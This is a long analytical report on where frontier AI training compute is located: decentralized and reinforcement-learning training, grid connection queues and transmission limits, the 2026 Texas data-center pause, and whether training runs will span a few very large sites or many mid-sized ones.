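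### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Reinforcement learning divides easily between sites that generate attempts at tasks and sites that update the model, and the two groups need to exchange very little data. The generating sites receive a new copy of the model from time to time and send back text and scores. A copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while a million tokens of attempts take up about 4 megabytes at 4 bytes per token. The generating sites don't need to communicate with each other, because each attempt is independent.

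The sites generating attempts also don't have to wait for the newest model. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they often use a version two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI, so they can keep generating while the next version is sent to them. The site that updates the model then has to run the attempts through the current version, which takes some extra computation.

Generating attempts also takes most of the chip time. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for each token, so their arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Updates use the chips more efficiently because all the tokens of an attempt can be processed together.

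Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, used this division in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2. It started with an existing model with 32 billion parameters and improved it using attempts generated by more than 800 machines connected over the internet. The software discarded groups of attempts that had all done equally well, since they gave the model nothing to learn from. This increased the share of the work devoted to generation. In total, the generating machines used four times as much computation as those that updated the model.

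At that ratio, four-fifths of the computation could run at scattered sites, and the other fifth would need fast connections. A frontier developer's ratio could be different, but the more of its training consists of reinforcement learning, the less it needs all its chips in one place. Prime Intellect nevertheless trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster.

### Can internet training catch up with the frontier?

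Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over home internet connections with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

Merging less often and compressing the changes solve most of that problem, but each participant still needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Pluralis Research, another startup, avoids this by giving each machine only some of the layers. The machines then have to pass intermediate results to each other, which Pluralis compresses by up to 100 times. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. This works better for larger models, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the computation but only doubles the traffic.

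Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet at frontier scale is probably technically feasible. It estimates that INTELLECT-1 could have used about 64 times as much computation with stronger compression alone. However, it doubts whether anyone could gather enough chips.

The largest training runs over the internet have grown by a factor of about 20 per year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown by a factor of 5 per year. In December 2025, frontier runs were about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

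Epoch AI considers two earlier projects to see whether the faster trend could last that long. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is six times the estimate for Grok 4, but frontier runs would probably be even larger by the time anyone had built such a network.

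The world has enough chips. The largest data centers in late 2025 held less than 2% of all AI computing capacity, so a network that borrowed 2% of the total would match them. The difficulty is persuading thousands of owners to lend or rent their chips to the same project for months.

The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. But the batch size and timing that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ for 20 participants with eight chips each, which would make the gap about 3,500-fold.

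Epoch AI therefore thinks projects that train over the internet are unlikely to match the computation used to train frontier models this decade. But it expects them to follow not far behind, which matters for rules that rely on training happening in large data centers.

### What changes for a company with its own fiber

None of this limits a large developer, which already owns or rents its chips and doesn't need volunteers to lend them. It can also connect its sites with links thousands of times faster than a volunteer's. It would use a few large sites rather than thousands of small ones, so less quality would be lost as the sites' copies of the model drift apart.

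Low-communication training would make such a network much cheaper. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design needs 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites because each exchange must finish in about a fifth of a second. If the sites merged one of 24 fragments of the model during each 4.8-second step, they would need about 10 terabits per second. Internet2's existing link could carry more than five times that much.

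But a developer with enough money for the chips has little reason to save on fiber. In that design, the whole network costs about 1% as much as the buildings and server racks. If 23 separate copies really needed 84% more computation, synchronous training would be by far the better choice, because using separate copies would save a small part of the budget and nearly double the rest.

If Google's results hold at larger scale and the loss of quality is close to zero, whether to decouple a run depends on other factors. A decoupled run keeps going when a site fails and can use older chips alongside new ones. Epoch AI cites these two advantages as a key reason Google DeepMind and Meta research such methods. A developer could also start with whatever fiber is available rather than wait for new cables.

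A developer could also combine the two approaches. Each copy in Google's system is an ordinary data-parallel job, so it could span several neighboring buildings that train synchronously. Two such groups of buildings in different parts of the country could merge their copies every few dozen steps. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, this would take about 14% more computation than training everything together, and the link between the groups could be far smaller than the ones Microsoft and Meta have built.

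## How much power can a single site get?

The largest AI site in operation, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, can supply about 1.2 gigawatts to its computing equipment. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, or roughly 3 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads.

Larger sites face long waits for grid connections and limited transmission lines. Utilities fear building for a customer who then leaves, and larger sites can put the grid's stability at risk. Generating gigawatts on site is also difficult. These obstacles make power slow and expensive to get, but none sets a fixed maximum. John Ketchum, the head of the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some locations could readily support 1 gigawatt but 5 gigawatts would "take some work."

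### Waiting for the grid

To get grid power, a data center's developer has to ask the local utility for a connection. Engineers then study whether the existing power plants, lines and substations could still serve everyone when demand peaks, and the utility builds whatever is missing. Large requests take longer because they usually need more new equipment. In 2025, Epoch AI put the wait for requests above 200 megawatts at more than 55 months.

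Construction is faster than getting a grid connection. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A developer that applied for a connection when construction began could wait a year or more for electricity after the data center was finished.

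The queue in Texas has since grown. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, reported that more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections from ERCOT, which operates the state's main grid. Together they had requested 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. The most Texas has ever used at once is 91 gigawatts, in July 2026.

Much of this demand will never appear, because a developer can request power in several places and build in only one. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that about 44 gigawatts of projects in the territory of Oncor, a Texas utility, met the requirements for ERCOT's first round of studies under new rules. Oncor's full list of requests totaled nearly 300 gigawatts.

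Those rules became final on June 18, 2026, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). ERCOT now studies large requests in batches, starting with one called Batch Zero. To enter it, most developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a gigawatt, which is enough to discourage speculators but a small part of a serious developer's budget. A site that draws one gigawatt in total would cost about $27 billion at the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2.

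### Transmission, contracts and stability

The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States have two 765-kilovolt circuits and carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A 10-gigawatt site would need more power than one of these corridors can deliver, and more than the Grand Coulee Dam, the country's largest power plant, can produce. It would have to draw on several plants over several lines, or generate much of its own power.

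China has fewer problems of this kind. Some of the high-voltage direct-current lines in China, India and the European Union carry more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. But the known Chinese AI sites are small. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026, by another Epoch AI estimate, or about 9% of what Colossus 2 has now. A shortage of advanced chips is therefore more likely than transmission to limit Chinese sites. However, Epoch AI focuses on the United States and says it may have missed a large site abroad.

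American utilities also worry about stranded investment. A utility that builds lines and substations for one customer expects to recover the cost from that customer over many years. If demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt, the utility must charge its other customers more or take the loss. Epoch AI suggests that this is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build data centers for them. The risk also gives utilities a reason to prefer several smaller customers in different places, because it is easier to find a new tenant for a 300-megawatt connection than for a 5-gigawatt one.

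Texas regulators have proposed shifting part of this risk to developers. Under the draft rules, a developer that withdraws a project of 75 megawatts or more must pay the utility's costs so far and gets back only 20% of its remaining security, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). If a developer had posted $50 million and the utility had spent $10 million, the developer would recover $8 million. Legislators and companies have objected, so the final rules may be more generous.

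Grid stability is also a concern because operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. The chips in a synchronous run compute and wait together, so a large cluster's power use can swing by hundreds of megawatts. Operators also have to be ready for a whole site to disconnect at once, and a 10-gigawatt site's demand would equal about 11% of Texas's record. Batteries, such as those at Colossus 2, can absorb some of the swings, but they cannot replace a site's full supply for long.

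### Gas turbines on site

Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. It said that exceeding this would require major infrastructure, such as a large gas pipeline.

Colossus 2 probably has more than a gigawatt of generating capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) calculates that the site's turbines could support about 900 megawatts of computing equipment by June 2026, and cooling and other overheads need power on top of that. Epoch AI expects the site to have enough power for 1.5 gigawatts of computing equipment in early 2027.

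This approach is much faster than waiting for the grid. SpaceXAI began clearing land in February 2025. The site could supply 239 megawatts to its computing equipment by October and 946 megawatts by June 2026, 16 months after clearing began. That is less than a third of the time Epoch AI gives for a large grid connection.

The turbines are across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly because SpaceXAI expected faster approval there. They stand on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant, which still has high-voltage lines to a 200-megawatt gas plant nearby, according to the data provider Cleanview. SpaceXAI also started with gas power at Colossus 1, its older Memphis site, which it powered up four months after the first mobile generators arrived. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, and SpaceXAI had asked for another 150.

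Most developers plan to use on-site generation only until they can get grid power. These generators also cause disputes over pollution. In February 2026 environmental groups were preparing to sue over unpermitted turbines at Colossus 2, according to the *xAI* entry in Baxtel's directory of data centers.

### Why smaller loads are easier to place

The US grid has a lot of unused capacity, but it is scattered. Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet peak demand, which occurs only a few hours a year, so much of this equipment is idle at other times. According to Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues (2025) found that the existing grid had room for 76 gigawatts of new data centers if these agreed to reduce their power use for 22 hours a year, when demand peaks.

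The 76 gigawatts are a national total, and other new users of electricity will compete for them. The gas plants that Epoch AI picked for its 23-site design are a better guide to how much spare power a single location has. All 23 have at least 300 megawatts to spare, but only six have more than 500, and none has a gigawatt. Two pairs of plants are very close together, but even combined, one pair has only about 850 megawatts to spare and the other about 900.

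A utility can often supply a few hundred megawatts years before it can supply a few gigawatts, because it can meet the smaller load mostly with unused capacity in its existing plants and lines, while the larger load has to wait for new ones. A data center might not get all of a plant's unused capacity, since the local lines may be full or the plant may be expensive to run all year.

### The largest sites so far

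Despite these obstacles, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found in June 2026. Epoch measures capacity as the number of H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000. Amazon's New Carlisle site, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have each led since then, and Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1,475,000.

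The trend is based on only ten observations, all of them estimates. When Epoch AI varied these estimates within their likely errors, annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold, or from doubling about every ten months to doubling about every five.

Part of this growth in computing capacity comes from better chips, which perform more computation per watt. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for computing capacity. Limits on power apply to the slower trend, but how large a model a developer can train at a single site depends on computing capacity.

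The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, the capacity available to computing hardware. The operating figures come from its database, except those for Fairwater Wisconsin, which come from *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). The planned figures come from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which lists the five sites with the largest plans. A dash means the site is not among those five.

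| Site | Owner | Operating IT power (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned completion | Date of operating estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 | 2027 | November 2026 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 | November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | – | – | November 2026 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | – | – | November 2026 |
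| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | – | – | November 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 2,263 | 2028 | July 2026 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle, for OpenAI | under construction | 1,750 | 2028 | November 2026 |
| Hyperion | Meta | under construction | 1,632 | 2028 | November 2026 |

The order of the top two is uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could have from about 890 to 1,740 megawatts. Epoch AI's November 6 ranking still listed it at 946 megawatts, the estimate for June, and put New Carlisle first. The increase since June is plausible, because the German report on the MLPerf benchmarks listed 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 in November, while Epoch AI's numbers for June add up to about 440,000.

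Epoch AI's definition of a data center can include several buildings with a shared owner or operator, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Some of the sites in the table may therefore train several models at once rather than one very large one. The sites also typically draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average.

Epoch AI assumes by default that total power is higher than IT power by about 20% at companies such as Google and Amazon and 40% elsewhere. At 40%, Abilene's total would be about 1.15 gigawatts. The site had 240 megawatts in October 2025, with 1.2 gigawatts planned, so Oracle and OpenAI have apparently completed nearly all of the plan in little more than a year.

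Fairwater Wisconsin has been slower. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts of total power by late 2027. The current projection is 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or between 2.7 and 3.2 gigawatts in total. That is about half a year later and perhaps slightly smaller, but the site is still on course to be larger than any other known planned site.

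If the power record continued to double every ten months from Colossus 2's present level, it would reach about 4,300 megawatts of IT power by the time Fairwater Wisconsin is complete, nearly twice what Fairwater will have. The growth of single sites may be slowing, but the list of planned sites is also incomplete, since Epoch AI includes a site only after construction has started. A developer could still start a larger site now and finish it by mid-2028, but would have to build about as fast as SpaceXAI has.

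Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and Fairwater Wisconsin would come close to the bottom of that range two years earlier. If the power of the largest site then doubled every ten months, a single site would pass 10 gigawatts around the start of 2030. It would have to overcome the transmission limits described above, since no existing US corridor can deliver that much power to one place. Large on-site power plants could help, and the developer Crusoe says its 1.8-gigawatt project in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. But nobody has yet built anything close to that size for AI.

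### The Texas pause

A government can also halt construction for reasons that have little to do with grid capacity. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the grid until they had completed an audit covering each project's finances, ownership, power and water use, and effects on its neighbors, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York had imposed a year-long halt on similar projects in July.

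The Texas order applied to data centers of every size in ERCOT's queue, so splitting a project into smaller sites within the state would not have avoided it. The order did not apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and sites that generated all their own power could probably avoid it too, according to National Law Review.

Using on-site gas for power became harder on September 21, when Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centers. Gas turbines need air pollution permits from that agency, even if the site never connects to the grid.

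ERCOT postponed Batch Zero on the day of the governor's first order. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the eligibility check to cover 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of about 200 gigawatts, or roughly 700 megawatts per project. In its August 20 *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT asked for more time to classify these projects. It kept the April 9, 2027, deadline for the study's results because it did not yet know how much the audit would delay them.

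The environmental agency resumed its reviews in November. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune article in La Nación, reports that the governor's office had told the agency ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. At least one approval has followed, an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

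Environmental permitting has resumed, but there is no public sign that grid connections have. By November 5, ERCOT had received answers about 93% of 465 projects. It plans to report its findings to the state's utility regulator on December 10, and the regulator is due to discuss them a week later.

The pause may also outlast the audit. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She has promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until the legislature passes stricter rules.

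Texas has 15 of the 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state, but none of the five with the largest plans. A long moratorium would therefore delay many projects without directly stopping the biggest ones under construction. It would also give developers a reason to spread their sites over several states, so that no single governor could hold up all their new capacity.

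## Will frontier compute split into many mid-sized sites?

The largest training runs of 2030 are more likely to occupy one to six very large sites than dozens of mid-sized ones. A reasonable benchmark for "mid-sized" is 300 to 800 megawatts of total power, the range for each site in Epoch AI's 23-site design. The rest of a developer's chips, which run experiments and serve users, are already spread over many sites of that size or smaller, and would stay that way even if every training run used only one campus.

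### How many sites does a run need?

The number of sites depends on how much computation the run takes and how much of it one site can do in the time available:

sites = *C* / (*P* × *e* × *u* × *t*)

*C* is the run's total FLOP, *P* is the power of one site in watts (joules per second), *e* is the peak number of FLOP the chips can perform per joule, *u* is utilization and *t* is the run's duration in seconds. *P* and *e* must cover the same electricity, so if *P* includes cooling, *e* must include it too.

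The 10-gigawatt design is a convenient check. Epoch AI allows about 196 kilowatts for each GB200 rack, overheads included, and a rack peaks at 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. That makes 1.84 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The average site has 435 megawatts, so in 100 days at 30% utilization it performs

4.35 × 10⁸ × 1.84 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The whole run takes 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 23 times as much. It would need only four sites if each were 3 gigawatts, roughly what Microsoft plans in Wisconsin.

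A developer can choose *P* within limits. The size of the largest site it can get sets the minimum number of sites, but it may prefer more, smaller ones.

### Efficient chips and efficient communication

More efficient chips reduce the number of sites a given run needs. If chips performed twice as many FLOP per joule, Epoch AI's run would need 5 gigawatts and 12 sites of the same average size.

Improvements in chips have been raising the computing capacity that sites get from each watt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 today, although Hyperion's planned computing equipment would draw only 31% more power. Among record-setting sites, computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so capacity per watt has grown about 1.43-fold a year.

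As chips become more efficient, a training run that once needed a very large site soon fits on a small one. Repeating a run the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in 100 days would take about 105 megawatts of GB200 racks at 8-bit precision and 30% utilization. If chip efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the same run would take about 25 megawatts four years later. Frontier runs spread to more sites only if their computation grows faster than site power and chip efficiency combined.

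Better communication between sites, by contrast, doesn't reduce the computation a run needs, so it doesn't reduce the power either. A slow network does affect the formula indirectly, by lowering utilization. In Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn, utilization fell from 51% to 49%, which would raise the number of sites needed by 4%.

Low-communication training can increase the total computing capacity needed. Epoch AI extrapolates that training 23 separate copies of a model takes about 84% more computation than ordinary training. A design with one copy at each of 23 sites would therefore need the capacity of about 42 such sites to finish on time. Adding copies at the extra sites would increase the required computation further.

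Efficient communication lowers the penalty for splitting a training run across sites. If that penalty is close to zero, a developer can accept five 400-megawatt power connections that are available now instead of waiting for one 2-gigawatt connection. The total power stays the same, but it is spread across more, smaller sites.

### Can one site still hold the largest run?

In late 2025, a single site had more than enough capacity for the largest known training run. Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, those runs add up to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Repeating Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, would have taken an estimated 36% of the site's capacity over that period.

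Lee's figure may be too high. Epoch AI later estimated that Atlanta had the equivalent of 370,000 H100s at the time. At the 16-bit precision Lee uses, those chips would need about 47% utilization to perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 95 days. Known training runs have achieved between 17% and 55%. At 30%, Atlanta could have performed about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still nearly twice as much as Grok 4's training required.

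Colossus 2 now has about four times the capacity Atlanta had then. At 30% utilization and 16-bit precision, it could do 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 7.6 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

But Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and there are no published compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, one finishing in November 2026 would use about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would need slightly more than all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at 16-bit precision, or a little over half of it at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chips' peak speed. A single site could therefore still be enough, but it would have little room for growth.

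### If runs grow faster than sites

If utilization and run duration stay the same, the number of sites needed per run grows when computation per run grows faster than site capacity. For example, if computation per run grows fivefold a year and the capacity of the largest site grows 3.3-fold, a run will need about 1.5 times as many sites each year (5 ÷ 3.3).

Both growth rates are uncertain, with Epoch AI giving a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year for runs and simulations ranging from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold for the largest site. The table shows the factor by which the number of sites per run changes each year, with an extra row for slower growth in runs. A factor below 1 means that each year's largest run needs a smaller share of the largest site than the previous year's did.

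| Growth of runs per year | Site capacity grows 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 5.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5-fold | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The left-hand column is probably the best guide for the next year or so. Epoch AI reviewed every known site that could set a record and concluded that, through 2028, the record was unlikely to grow faster than it had in the past. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth from Colossus 2's present capacity to Hyperion's at the start of 2028 would be about 2.3-fold a year. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year.

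Longer training runs would reduce the number of sites each run needs. According to Epoch AI, the time frontier models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Because computation per run has grown fivefold a year, the useful FLOP per second needed for each run has grown only about 3.6-fold. Dividing that by the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power per site leaves growth of 8% a year in sites per run.

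Training time can't keep increasing at this rate, because a long run commits the developer to old methods and old chips. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date. Starting it earlier gives it more time, *T*, but Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, which together make 4.05-fold. What the run achieves is then proportional to

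*T* / 4.05^*T*

with *T* in years. This is highest at 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years, which is about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027, though its interval extends from 2025 to 2029. After that, a developer that wants to maintain fivefold growth has to add chips faster, either by building larger sites or by using more of them.

Training runs that now take about 100 days could last much longer before reaching the limit. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would need only nine of its 23 sites if it lasted 8.6 months.

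Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because it uses chips less efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. If half of a run's FLOP are pre-training at 30% utilization and half are reinforcement learning at 10%, the run takes twice as much chip time as it would entirely at 30%, and reinforcement learning takes up three-quarters of that time.

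Distant sites can do most of that work, so a developer could keep pre-training on one large campus and generate the attempts at mid-sized sites. This is perhaps the easiest way to spread a frontier run across several sites, because it needs neither a 6-petabit network nor separately trained copies of the model.

### Site sizes in 2030

These growth rates could not plausibly continue for long. Suppose today's largest run fills one site the size of Colossus 2, the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, and the computing capacity of the largest site grows 3.3-fold. In four years, a run would need about five sites. If each site's power grew 2.3-fold a year, its computing equipment would then draw about 35 gigawatts, and all five sites together would draw around twice the record demand of Texas. The five sites would cost about $5 trillion at Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt.

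A safer starting point is the total power a run might use. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will use 4 to 16 gigawatts. The table shows how many sites of various sizes this would require, rounded up, with site sizes also measured in total power.

| Size of each site | Sites for a 4-gigawatt run | Sites for a 16-gigawatt run |
|---|---|---|
| 9 gigawatts | 1 | 2 |
| 3 gigawatts | 2 | 6 |
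| 1 gigawatt | 4 | 16 |
| 435 megawatts | 10 | 37 |
| 100 megawatts | 40 | 160 |

The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which extends past growth to June 2030. If single sites became that large, a 1-gigawatt site would seem mid-sized, though only a few AI sites have that much power today. The second row is about the size of Fairwater Wisconsin when complete. If the largest sites stopped growing at that size, a training run would need two to six of them.

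Only the 435-megawatt row, the average site size in Epoch AI's design, describes many mid-sized sites. That arrangement would become likely if developers could not get gigawatts of power in one place, or if they could get small connections so much sooner that they preferred them. The arrangement in the last row would give a developer more sites to build and maintain without making power much easier to find.

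### Will runs keep growing fivefold a year?

Developers may have better uses for their chips than ever-larger final training runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that leading companies use much of their computing power for experiments to find out which training methods work. It adds that Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, but observers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If scale alone improves models only a little, a developer has less reason to look for a second site.

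But experiments might only postpone the large runs. In the same article, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says developers want to be sure of their algorithms before committing to an expensive run. A successful round of experiments could therefore lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs.

The supply of chips sets a more distant limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew fivefold a year without becoming longer, the largest run's share of the world's chips would roughly double each year. At 30% utilization and 16-bit precision, a 100-day run the size of Grok 4 takes about 195,000 H100s, or 1.3% of the 15 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in a little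 over six years. A single developer would reach its limit sooner, because it has only a fraction of the world's chips.

Developers' budgets are growing fast enough to support large runs for some time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much performance as it did the year before, so the developers' computing power could grow faster than their spending.

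### What forecasters and builders expect

In 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to expand single sites to several gigawatts before training across several sites, although elsewhere the same study puts single sites at up to a gigawatt. Epoch expected clusters above 10 gigawatts to connect sites of between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts each. Construction so far better fits the higher figure for single sites. Two sites already have more than a gigawatt of computing equipment, and five are planned to have more than 1.5 gigawatts.

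Li and colleagues at Meta are more definite, writing that power demand and grid constraints prevent single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in synchronous training. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Meta's own Prometheus cluster, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in and around New Albany, or with the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2.

The argument is more convincing for the next generation of models, which they expect to need millions of GPUs. In Epoch AI's design, 3.7 million GPUs use 10 gigawatts, or 2.7 gigawatts per million. At that rate, Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site, could just about power one million GPUs, and three million would need about three such sites.

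Microsoft has built its network on similar reasoning. Epoch AI quotes its aim as "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). But Microsoft also owns Fairwater Wisconsin, so its plans point to a few very large sites that it can use together, rather than to smaller ones. A network also lets a developer expand beyond a campus's original plan by connecting another site.

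There are fewer forecasts of sites becoming smaller. The closest is *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) by Uptime Institute, a company that advises data center operators. Uptime expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in active use. That calculation seems to leave out the power used by data centers that open but fall short of their plans, so the true share could be higher even if both estimates are right.

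This is a good reason to distrust announcements but a weaker reason to expect mid-sized training sites. Uptime Institute's figures cover data centers in general and include projects that may never start construction, while Epoch AI's list of planned sites includes only those already under construction. A site can also fall well short of its plan and still be large, since even half of Fairwater Wisconsin's planned computing power would be more than 1.1 gigawatts.

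What companies are building best supports the position that each training run will use a few very large sites. Uptime Institute's discount is a reason to doubt the planned dates and sizes, but 435-megawatt sites would become a developer's main option for a run only if it gave up on gigawatt campuses altogether.

### A developer's fleet is larger than any one run

A fleet is all the computing capacity a developer uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had a fleet of about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The largest site at the time, Amazon's New Carlisle, had about 470,000, so all five developers needed more than one site, wherever they did their training.

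OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, faster than the record capacity for a single site grew. If the fleet keeps growing faster than the largest site, it will spread over more sites each year, even if each training run stays at one site.

Much of AI developers' computing is not used for major training runs. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference. The other half went to research and development, where most spending is on work other than the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest included experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

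If OpenAI's 2024 share still applied in 2025, final runs would have taken about 5% of all its computing that year. But a final run is concentrated in a few months. A single run that used the whole 5% in 100 days would occupy about 18% of the fleet during that time, or roughly 310,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which is less than Fairwater Atlanta alone had. A company can therefore need many sites even when its largest run fits on one. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from two years and treats spending as if it were computation.

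Older sites also keep compute dispersed, because a campus too small for the next frontier run can still serve users or run experiments for years. Being closer to users is a weaker reason to spread out. Epoch AI estimates that proximity would save at most about 25 milliseconds, while users often wait seconds for an answer to begin.

Most AI sites are already mid-sized or smaller. Epoch AI counted 15.1 gigawatts of computing power at 96 sites, an average of 157 megawatts each. The five largest had about 26% of the total, and the other 91 averaged 123 megawatts. Smaller sites are harder to find, so the average for all AI data centers is probably lower.

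Google's fleet comes closest to the pattern of many mid-sized sites. In June 2026, it had 13 operating sites in Epoch AI's data, with 47,000 to 310,000 H100 equivalents each and about 1.7 million in total. Four of them, in Council Bluffs, Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln, are grouped around the Iowa–Nebraska border. Together they had about 510,000 H100 equivalents, as much as OpenAI's Abilene site at the time. Google could use the four as one large cluster if the network links between them are good enough.

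But Google is also building much larger sites. Epoch AI expects Google's Goodnight site to have 2 million H100 equivalents by October 2027, more than those 13 sites had combined. Another, in Fort Wayne, should reach 1.4 million by April 2028. Google has the most experience of training across data centers, and these larger sites give it the option of running its largest jobs in one place.

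## What can outsiders observe when a run is spread over several sites?
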